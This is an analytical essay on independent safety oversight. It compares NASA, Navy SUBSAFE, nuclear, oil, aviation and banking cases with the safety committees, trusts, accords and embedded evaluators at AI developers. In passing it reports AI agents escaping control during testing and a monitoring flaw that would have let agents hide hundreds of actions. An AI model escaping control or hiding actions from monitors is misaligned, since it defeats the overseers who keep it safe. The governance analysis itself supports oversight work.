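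NASA also did not formally declare a mishap during the Starliner flight. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* reports the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's view that a declaration would have made the agency's safety office responsible for the investigation. Without one, the panel said, it remained unclear for too long who owned the risk and who could make decisions. A safety office that gains authority only when a mishap is declared depends on the person who declares it.

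The same panel had praised NASA's handling of Starliner a year earlier, according to Tribou (2025) in *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. The contrast suggests that outsiders can miss a bad decision process when the final decision is good. In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, Roberto (2026) sees many of the problems that he and his colleagues had found in their research on Columbia. They argued that leaders sometimes play down ambiguous threats, and they examined why technical experts found it hard to dissent.

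NASA may become less able to keep its technical authorities strong. In its report on 2025, the panel named technical authority, the workforce and budgets among the agency's biggest challenges. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that the panel also warned that cuts would leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960. Headquarters can pay for independent engineers only if the agency still employs enough engineers who understand the spacecraft.

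### How SUBSAFE divides authority

The Columbia board cited the US Navy as an example for NASA. In April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank on a deep test dive with 129 people on board. Two months later the Navy began SUBSAFE, a programme covering the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out and those that let the boat surface after flooding. The Navy limited how deep each submarine could go and how it could manoeuvre until the boat had been recertified.

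SUBSAFE splits decisions between three groups. A programme manager controls the money and schedule for building or repairing a submarine. A technical authority owns the safety requirements and decides which designs are acceptable. A separate safety and quality office checks evidence that each boat meets the requirements. The manager can change a requirement only if both other groups approve.

Suppose the technical authority has approved two valves for a pipe that carries seawater. The programme manager may pick the cheaper one or the one that arrives sooner. If both are late, he still can't approve a third. He can look for savings, but only among the options the technical authority has approved. This answers O'Keefe's worry fairly well, since the manager remains responsible for the submarine and loses only the power to decide what is safe enough.

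The board also noted that SUBSAFE grants few waivers and is "relatively immune to budget pressures". Because the technical staff own the standards, they take part in ordinary decisions while remaining independent, which would be hard for a unit that only audits finished work.

The director of the Navy's nuclear reactor programme serves for at least eight years, which protects him from pressure because he can outlast most of the officers whose requests he refuses. By 2003 the programme had operated reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. This record is good evidence that accidents happen less often than about once in 1,800 reactor-years, but it does not show how much less often.

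### What the submarine record can show

Navy officials told Congress in 2003 that the service had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since SUBSAFE began, USS Scorpion in 1968, which the Navy had not certified under the program. At the earlier rate of one loss every three years, the Navy would have lost about 20 submarines since then, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

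However, much else changed over the same period. Many of the submarines lost earlier were small and primitive, while later ones had better steel, welding and navigation, and better-trained crews. SUBSAFE probably deserves a good part of the credit, since it targets the failures thought to have sunk Thresher, but nobody can separate its effect from those of the other changes by counting losses.

The loss of Scorpion is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because the cause of the sinking is still in dispute. The Navy had postponed some of the submarine's SUBSAFE work and restricted its depth, which suggests that the waiver led to the loss. But if a torpedo exploded on board, as some investigators believed, full certification might not have saved the boat.

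The Navy's programme has had weaknesses too. The Navy set up the separate safety and quality office only in 1985, after a review of whether standards had slipped over the previous two decades. Independent checks also failed to catch a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma who falsified strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls. According to the US Justice Department, she did so from 1985 until 2017, for about half of the steel the foundry cast for the Navy. No submarine sank because of this, and the design margins may have helped. But the case shows that an office with power over money, staff and waivers can still depend on one person's laboratory records.

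The board also cited a civilian example, the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that verifies that rockets are ready before they launch US Air Force satellites and is free of cost and schedule pressure. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9 per cent for those launches, against 14.6 per cent for commercial ones, and credited the verification for the difference. The two percentages are not enough to support that conclusion, because the Air Force also paid for different rockets and payloads and had more reason than a commercial customer to spend money on avoiding failure.

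### The nuclear rule and Davis-Besse

Federal law requires American nuclear plants to have independent quality assurance staff. Appendix B of the reactor licensing regulations (10 CFR Part 50), which dates from 1970, requires these staff to report to a management level high enough to give them authority and organisational freedom, including "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". They must also have direct access to the managers they need to reach.

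The rule is unusual in explicitly addressing conflicts with the deadline, but it is much less specific about how to protect the staff. It lets companies choose their own structure and sets no minimum budget or number of inspectors. A company can therefore meet the wording on reporting lines with a small department whose staff expect to return to jobs in the plant.

Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, had a quality assurance department under this rule. In March 2002 workers there found a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed to hold the pressure, was keeping the reactor's water in.

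The acid had been visible for years. During a refuelling shutdown in 2000, workers did not clean all of it off the lid before the plant restarted. A quality assurance audit of that shutdown praised the engineers for their persistence in cleaning it. The company, FirstEnergy, later concluded that its managers had focused on production and had done the minimum needed to satisfy the regulator. Its review of the quality assurance department found that the staff had come to accept much the same standards as the people they were checking.

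Davis-Besse had the reporting line, but its auditors failed Woods's tests of being informed and independent. To check that the cleaning was complete, somebody had to look at the lid, which was hard to reach, and doubt colleagues who said they had finished. A clause about organisational freedom cannot make auditors doubt their colleagues. Hiring auditors from other plants, or sending an outsider on every major inspection, would make such doubt more likely.

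The regulator also gave way to schedule pressure. In August 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked plants at risk of cracks in the reactor lid to inspect it by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its planned shutdown in the spring, and commission staff drafted an order to close the plant. The two sides compromised on a shutdown date of 16 February 2002. The commission's inspector general found that a wish to reduce the cost to the company had strongly influenced that decision. The commission fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million in 2005, and the company admitted in 2006 that it had made false statements to the commission.

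We can't infer from this one plant how often quality assurance staff stop bad work elsewhere, because repairs made in time seldom make the news. But the case does show that a legal requirement for independence is not enough.

### BP after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill from a well that BP owned. In *Disastrous Decisions* (2012), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that BP's engineers answered to the managers responsible for the cost and progress of the well. When engineers disagreed about a cheaper design, nobody with technical authority outside that group had to approve the choice.

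Hopkins recommends that engineers and safety staff report through a central line to a senior executive, alongside the line of managers who run each business. He thinks a company's structure shapes its culture, so people speak more freely once their pay and promotion no longer depend on the manager whose schedule they would delay. The usual advice is instead to change attitudes first.

BP adopted a similar structure later in 2010. It created a safety and operational risk function that reported to the chief executive and placed its own specialists in the operating businesses, where they could intervene to stop work. This arrangement is meant to resolve Woods's conflict, since the specialists see the daily work but report outside those businesses.

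The reform is consistent with Hopkins's argument but is a poor test of it. BP also sold many of its businesses and faced new regulators, criminal penalties and public anger. Any of these changes could explain a later fall in accidents, and a large oil company can go many years without a major blowout under either structure.

### Boeing's delegated inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration lets selected Boeing employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, because it does not have enough engineers to check everything itself. These employees must be independent in this role, although they work for Boeing. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, investigators found that some of these employees had felt pressure from managers.

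Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law makes the FAA approve the people chosen for this work and forbids supervisors from interfering with them. It also required a panel of outside experts to review safety management and culture at manufacturers with this delegated authority.

The panel reported on Boeing in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews and several surveys. It found that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. Some opportunities remained, particularly over salaries and the ranking that decides whom Boeing lays off first. The panel also found that senior managers and other employees described the company's safety culture differently.

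Salary and layoff rankings are easy to overlook because they never appear on a certificate. An engineer who refuses to sign one may keep her job title and legal protection but be near the top of a layoff list 18 months later, and it would be very difficult to prove that her refusal was the reason. Taking salary and layoff decisions away from the managers whose work she reviews would protect her better than a ban on retaliation, which she can invoke only after it has happened.

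The panel did not measure how often retaliation occurred, and its surveys reflect the views of people who chose to answer. At a Senate hearing with panel members that April, Maria Cantwell, the committee's chair, said there was more to do to implement the recommendations, according to a text published by her office (2024). Boeing says it has made changes in response, in a company announcement reproduced by AviationPros as *Boeing releases 4th annual safety report*. The announcement does not show whether engineers feel safer refusing.

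In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight. The FAA then barred Boeing from raising production of the model above 38 aircraft a month until the agency was satisfied with the company's quality control. Unlike an independent inspector, who has to resist pressure to finish more aircraft, a cap removes the reward for finishing more than the limit.

For much of 2024 the cap did not restrict production, because Boeing was building well under 38 aircraft a month while it dealt with quality problems and a strike. The cap mainly mattered later, when Boeing wanted to build more and had to show the FAA that it could do so safely. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. Such a limit is much easier to enforce than a ban on putting pressure on engineers, because manufacturers can plan for it and anyone can count finished aircraft. But it does not control how carefully Boeing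 builds the aircraft it is allowed to produce.

### Evidence from banks

Accidents are so rare that comparing safety functions across airlines or nuclear plants gives little statistical evidence. Banks offer more data. Their risk managers limit how much the bank can lose, often against the wishes of traders and lenders whose bonuses grow with the business they bring in.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied large American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk function was. The index covers whether the chief risk officer is a senior executive and among the five best-paid people, how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee is.

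One measure of risk was the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. Companies that scored higher on the index had smaller falls the following year. Those with stronger risk functions before the 2008 financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better results during it.

Comparing pay is a good way to measure how much a company values the officer whose job is to object on safety grounds. An independent safety head who earns a quarter of what the production head earns probably has less influence than the organization chart suggests. Staff notice the gap, and ambitious ones will prefer to work in production.

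But a cautious chief executive may both pay the risk officer well and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officer's status would not be the cause of the safer lending. Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by comparing the same company at different times and by using the previous year's index. Neither step removes the problem, because a company that becomes more cautious can change both the officer's pay and its lending over a few years.

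The finding carries over to hazardous technology only in part. A bank's share price moves every day, so its risk function gets frequent evidence about whether its limits are working, but a reactor lid can corrode for years while production figures look excellent. Shareholders bear much of a bank's losses, so they have a reason to support the risk officer. People living near a chemical plant bear some of its accident risk but have no vote on who checks it. The study would be hard to repeat for safety bodies at AI developers because there are few frontier companies and they are young. The index also measures status and pay, so it can't show whether protecting a safety unit's budget helps beyond making its head a senior executive.

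## Independent safety functions inside AI developers

Federal law requires nuclear plants to have independent quality assurance staff. No comparable rule covers AI developers, which mostly design their own safety bodies and can close them.

### Teams that OpenAI closed

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, the same month both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, blamed the team's shortage of chips on the company's focus on launching products, according to The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute*. In October 2024 OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team, which studied whether the company and the wider world were prepared for AI that can do most human work. The team's head, Miles Brundage, left at the same time. In February 2026 OpenAI broke up Mission Alignment, a small team that promoted the company's stated purpose among staff and the public.

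OpenAI generally moved the remaining staff to other teams, so the closures may have reduced safety work less than it appears. Woods wanted safety staff to take part in everyday decisions, and a researcher on a product team sees more of them. But she works for the manager whose launch she might delay. All three teams depended on OpenAI's managers for staff and money, and none could stop a release, so the company broke no rule by closing them.

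Managers also control who stays. In October 2026 three OpenAI safety researchers announced that the company had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI told the Associated Press that they had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Mowshowitz writes that all three had worked closely on METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and that they were accused of sharing information with outsiders working on safety. The public can't tell whether the dismissals were fair, but even if they were, other employees will probably be more careful about what they tell an outside evaluator.

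### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has much more formal power than those teams had. OpenAI created it in May 2024 with Sam Altman as a member. He left in September 2024, when the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business gave the committee its present authority. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter.

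State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, supervise charities. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, reviewed the change and agreed not to oppose it if OpenAI accepted conditions. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI that sets out the committee's powers, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same powers.

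- The committee oversees and reviews how OpenAI handles safety and security when it develops and deploys models.
- It can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting the release of a model, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
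- Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board and may not be a director of the company, but can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors receive. The first chair under these rules was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist.

On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must also consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.

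The rule on resources is unusually strong. The company must give the nonprofit the staff, models and support it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides, and the company cannot end the agreement without the nonprofit's consent. NASA's safety offices never had an agreement like this with the Shuttle programme. But the agreement sets no minimum level of resources, so it protects the committee only if the nonprofit's board asks for enough.

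The conditions are weaker on who does the overseeing. They bar the committee's chair from the company's board and required one more nonprofit director to serve only the nonprofit within a year. The other nonprofit directors may sit on both boards, and would then be overseeing a company they also help to run. The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers must train these directors every year on keeping their two duties separate. Robert Weissman, who leads the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

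The committee's explicit power to halt applies to releases, but OpenAI's worst known incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, happened during testing or training. Since the committee oversees development as well as deployment, it could argue that it may stop a training run too. A company with a deadline could reply that the memorandum does not mention that power.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the committee has ever stopped anything. In a November 2025 interview with the Associated Press, Kolter declined to say whether it had, because its proceedings are confidential. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems and Altman gave the public explanations. A committee can influence managers without using its veto if they fix problems because they expect it to object, but outsiders could not distinguish such a committee from one that approved everything.

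### Who can enforce the conditions

OpenAI can rewrite its own safety framework, but the California memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, and must give 21 days' written notice before it approves certain larger changes, such as a new mission for the company. The attorney general can hire experts to review those larger changes at the nonprofit's expense. Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter.

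These are rights to information, and the attorney general would still have to persuade a judge to block a change. Delaware's attorney general is in a similar position because she represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. An employee or customer who thought the company had ignored the committee would have to persuade one of these two officials to act. Not For Private Gain, whose campaigners had opposed the original plan, counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). They called the result a substantial improvement, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose.

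California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both OpenAI's nonprofit and its company on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the suit makes two claims, one under the state's unfair competition law and the other under public nuisance law. Neither claim is that OpenAI broke the memorandum. Bonta's office says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI said the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had found. No court has ruled. If Bonta's figure is right, the committee's powers did not prevent a long series of failures, although nobody outside OpenAI knows which of them the committee heard about.

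### Anthropic's officer and trust

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since rewritten, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves or rejects the training and release decisions that the policy covers. The officer also checks that the policy has enough resources, receives reports of breaches and tells the board about serious ones. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

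On paper, that lets the officer block a release by withholding approval. But the officer works for the chief executive, who also has to sign. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. Kaplan knew more about the models than any outsider could, but he was responsible for improving them. The official at the Johnson Space Center who had to assess his own activities was in a similar position. Amodei announced Anthropic's two delays of November 2026 himself, so they are weak evidence of what the officer could do against Amodei's wishes.

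The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic described publicly in 2023, is further from the business because its trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors, and eventually a majority. The trust can't halt a model, but it can elect directors who would, or who would replace a chief executive who refused to. This process is slow. If staff found a dangerous fault a few days before a release, the trustees could do little except contact the directors they had chosen.

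The trust's main weakness is that a large enough majority of shareholders can change it and its powers without the trustees' consent, though the majority required grows as the trust gains power. Anthropic filed its registration statement in October 2026. Early investors bought their shares knowing about the trust, but a stock listing brings in shareholders who may care only about the price. How much that matters depends on the votes their shares carry. A listing also makes it riskier for the company to change the trust quietly, because a listed company can be sued for misdescribing its governance to investors. This legal risk does not protect the trust from a change that shareholders make openly.

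### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council is made up of senior employees, so the people who run the business appoint and pay its members. When the Associated Press asked companies about their safety arrangements in October 2026, Google pointed to a post in which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that the company did appropriate testing. Meta mentioned its updated standards for training and releasing its most capable models, and its work on how its board operates. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which develops the Grok models, did not respond. In their answers, neither Google nor Meta named anyone who could stop a release against management's wishes.

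### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the 308-word White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces each company's four commitments.

1. Run "robust internal controls" that monitor its models during training and deployment, especially for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and that keep them from breaking into other systems.
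2. "Empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls.
4. Choose an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive reports from both the internal team and the outsiders.

Unlike the explicit halt power of OpenAI's committee, the accord covers training. It also lets safety staff and auditors report to the board without going through a product manager. It barely addresses the other parts of independence, with no budget for the internal team, no protection for its members' jobs and no power for anybody to stop a release or a training run. A company could satisfy the second commitment with three people who report once a year. The companies choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they agreed on no common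 testing method.

The accord is also voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as corporate self-policing, a term close to the one Trump used.

David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said the accord was "no substitute for hard law" and left companies a lot of freedom. He added that new generations of models now arrive within weeks of each other. That pace is a particular problem for the fourth commitment. If a company released a model every six weeks and its board committee met every three months, it could release two models between meetings. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, said the voluntary commitments that companies made under President Biden included specific guidelines on testing and transparency, which this accord lacks. Graham Steele, a former Treasury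 official, warned that evaluators hired by a company are open to pressure from it.

The Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, makes the best case for the accord. Companies can change their controls as the technology changes, and their auditors need no government licence. An audit done beforehand would help a court tell recklessness from an honest mistake, and federal agencies might punish a company that broke a public promise. But Cato notes that nobody has said who decides whether controls are "robust", and that a new developer that never signed has made no commitment.

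Robinson's criticism seems stronger to me on deadlines, because a company that can define its own controls can also define them more narrowly in a busy month. But the accord has had some effect. When OpenAI announced its outside assessors in November, it linked them to its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Embedded evaluators

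Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) went further than the accord. He promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place among a bank's staff. Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

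Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the evaluation work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. Some evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer with which they do other significant business. Accenture does not meet that standard because of the joint group, and a harsh report could cost it far more than the evaluation contract. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

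By mid-October, six METR researchers had Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of outside assessment, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the terms for two of them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

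| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, as promised | Four months | Six weeks at first |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share freely | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publishing | No veto, but Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
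| Power to stop a release or training run | None | None | None |

METR's work at OpenAI covers a single large training run, which is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find faults in models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list.

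The limits on conversations with employees may matter most. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. The assessors also cannot read the company's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. At Davis-Besse, the auditors needed somebody to tell them that the lid was still dirty. An employee who knows about a similar problem is the one least likely to want OpenAI involved, especially after the October dismissals.

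Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them far more. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to be somewhat cautious, because an evaluator who works with several developers could carry one company's secrets to another.

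Outside researchers have found serious problems even with narrow access. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test its monitoring of AI agents. They worked under escort, on devices that never left the building. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its live safeguards, but the researchers did not verify the fixes. They published only a broad summary of their 61-page report and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Apollo has better terms because it can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

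Small teams also run out of time. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer, and contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. He suggests that the number of evaluators should rise as models become more capable.

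The comparison with banks also fails because a bank cannot dismiss examiners whose findings it dislikes, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and could decline to invite them again. Evaluators who want to return therefore have a reason to soften their criticism. Paying them from an independent fund would remove the company's control over their income, but they would still need its permission for access.

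## Minimum staffing levels, from ships to AI developers

Jacob Krell suggests that an AI developer should have more evaluators as its models become more capable, which would be a minimum staffing level. Older industries set such minimums in three ways. A rule can require certain posts to be filled at all times, as aviation rules do for an airliner's two pilots. It can tie the number of staff to the workload, as some hospital rules do for nurses, partly because fewer patients tend to die where each nurse has fewer to look after. Or it can require a company to calculate how many people its tasks need and justify the number to a regulator.

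### Posts that somebody must always fill

Four years after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a staffing rule for nuclear control rooms, 10 CFR 50.54(m). According to NRC guidance, the rule requires a minimum number of licensed operators and senior operators on shift at all times to handle both normal operation and emergencies.

A post like this needs about five operators. A week has 168 hours, and an operator who works a 40-hour week but spends a sixth of that time on leave, off sick or in training covers about 33 of them. Four posts therefore need about 20 operators. If the plant employs exactly 20 and two resign, it can still fill every post, but only by making the others work longer. The NRC's early work on the subject, *Task HF1*, covered overtime, shift length and rotation as well as crew size.

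Companies find it hard to evade this staffing minimum. The NRC licenses each operator, so a plant can't fill a post by giving a clerk a new title, and an inspector can check the number at any hour by counting the people in the control room.

A fixed minimum number of operators suits reactors that resemble one another, but it may be too high for a new design that needs less human intervention. NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing* describes how companies can ask for exemptions. A newer American rule in the eCFR instead requires the applicant to write a staffing plan and support it with analysis of what the operators will have to do. The rule also lets a plant depart from its licence in an emergency if nothing the licence allows would protect the public, but a senior operator or another licensed operator has to approve, so qualified staff make the decision rather than managers with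 a production target.

### Staffing that a company must justify

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) relies more on making companies justify their staffing. ONR's *LC 36* reproduces Licence Condition 36, which requires a nuclear operator to "provide and maintain adequate financial and human resources" for safety. The operator must also control any change to its organisation or resources that may affect safety, classify the change by importance and document why it is safe. ONR can order the operator to halt a change, and the operator then needs ONR's consent to resume.

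The operator keeps a nuclear baseline so that inspectors can compare changes against it. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* defines this as the operator's means of demonstrating that its structure, staffing and skills are sufficient to manage nuclear safety. The baseline covers the whole organisation, including engineers at head office who never work a shift. ONR uses a separate term, minimum staff complement, for the qualified workers who must always be present.

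A simple minimum of five inspectors lets a company cut its engineers instead, whereas Condition 36 requires it to justify those cuts too. ONR can also act before anyone leaves, which matters because experienced staff may not return if a regulator objects a year later.

A company could still make a large cut in small steps. Suppose it has 60 safety engineers and removes three at a time, arguing each time that three posts make little difference. After eight rounds it has 36. ONR calls this "salami slicing" and expects companies to guard against it. Its inspectors also have to confirm that the people in post can do their jobs to the required standard. They look for persistent shortages, delayed maintenance and people who stay in posts for long periods without being fully qualified. A company that uses contractors must keep enough expertise of its own to supervise them, which NASA failed to do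 with its Shuttle contractor.

The weakness is that the company writes its own baseline and knows more about its work than ONR does. ONR wants the baseline to show that the organisation is the right size, because a company could otherwise assume its current staffing is adequate. The guidance describes powers and inspection methods, so it is not evidence of how well inspectors resist a determined company.

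### Safe manning of ships

Under the international convention on safety at sea, a merchant ship above a certain size must carry a minimum safe manning document, which lists the crew it needs to sail. The country where the ship is registered, known as the flag state, issues the document, usually after the owner has proposed a crew. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, publishes principles for setting crew numbers but does not approve them.

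Unlike a nuclear plant's owner, a shipowner can choose a regulator, by registering the ship in a country with which he has no other connection. Flag states earn fees from registration, and if one requires a crew of 14, the owner can take the ship and the fees to another that accepts 11. Even if every official acts honestly, this competition pushes crews towards the smallest number that any popular registry allows.

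*A culture of adjustment* (Baumler, De Klerk and colleagues, 2020) examines the rules on seafarers' work and rest. It was written for the World Maritime University, which the IMO founded. According to the summary on the Seafarers' Trust website, manning levels in most instances did not follow the IMO's principles. Nearly every group interviewed, apart from a few shipowners' organisations, criticised the limits in the present rules.

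International rules require ships' officers to have at least 77 hours of rest a week, which leaves at most 91 hours for work. On a small ship with only two officers to stand watch, each does 12 hours a day, or 84 a week. Only seven hours remain for cargo, paperwork, drills and inspections. A third officer would cut each officer's watch to 56 hours a week and leave 35 for other work.

Crews that run out of hours can leave work undone, break the rest rules or record false hours. *Ship first* (2020), an article in *Marine Policy*, reports that almost all the seafarers in its study had adjusted their records. They mainly feared what would happen if an inspection found a breach, and many worried about their jobs. Flag states, port authorities and companies seemed to ignore the changes, so altering a record carried little risk. Lloyd's List's *'Systemic failures' of safe manning rules* adds that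 inspectors rarely check whether the records are accurate.

This does not give a rate for the world's fleet, because interviewees may differ from other seafarers. Unions also have an interest in larger crews. But *Systemic failures in work and rest hours regulations putting lives at risk* (2020), from the Nautilus Federation of seafarers' unions, reports that more than 85 per cent of the participants who were not seafarers also knew of the malpractice. It seems unlikely that so many of them would invent it.

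False records also weaken the manning rule, because a ship's rest records are an outsider's best evidence of whether its crew is too small. When two exhausted officers falsely record the rest that the law requires, they make it look as if two officers are enough.

### The American nursing-home rule

In May 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs America's main public health insurance programmes, set a national staffing ratio for nursing homes in those programmes. The table applies the ratio to a home with 100 residents.

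| | Hours per resident per day | Hours per day for 100 residents |
|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | 0.55 | 55 |
| Nurse aides | 2.45 | 245 |
| Any nursing staff | 0.48 | 48 |
| Total | 3.48 | 348 |

The rule also required a registered nurse on site at all hours. For a home with 20 residents, the ratio alone would require 11 hours of registered nursing a day, but round-the-clock coverage would require 24. The round-the-clock requirement was stricter than the ratio for any home with fewer than 44 residents, so it burdened small rural homes most.

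Bloomberg Government's *HHS Moves to Kill Biden-Era Nursing Home Staffing Standards* (2025) reports that Republican states and industry groups sued, calling the standards an existential threat to nursing homes. In 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down both the ratio and the permanent post. It relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Congress had required a registered nurse for only eight consecutive hours a day. A court in Iowa also ruled against the standards in June, and in July Congress barred the agency from enforcing them until 30 September 2034.

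CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025) followed in December and restored the eight-hour requirement. Besides the rulings and the ban, CMS cited rural and tribal homes' trouble recruiting, a projected national shortage of 295,800 nurses, and concern that homes unable to comply might close. The National Indian Health Board had warned that closures in tribal communities would separate elders from their people. HHS (2025), CMS's parent department, announced the repeal as a way to widen access to care.

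This objection is serious, because a resident whose home closes may have to move far from her family. But the 2024 rule had an exemption process, and the shortage of nurses is partly due to the wages that homes offer. Nobody ever enforced the rule, so we can't know how many homes would have hired staff, obtained exemptions or closed.

Manatt's *Trump Administration Repeals Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* notes that the repeal left in place stronger requirements for homes to assess their own staffing needs. These requirements resemble Britain's nuclear baseline, but they include no power like ONR's to stop a staffing cut before it happens.

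### What state floors did to staffing

Many American states have their own minimums, which provide better evidence than the federal rule. The health economists Min Chen and David Grabowski (2015) studied changes in California and Ohio and found that the minimums raised total nursing hours per resident by about 5 per cent. However, the rules counted nurses and aides alike, so homes used fewer nurses relative to aides. They also cut staff whom the rules did not count. Even so, inspectors found fewer severe faults, and some residents' health improved.

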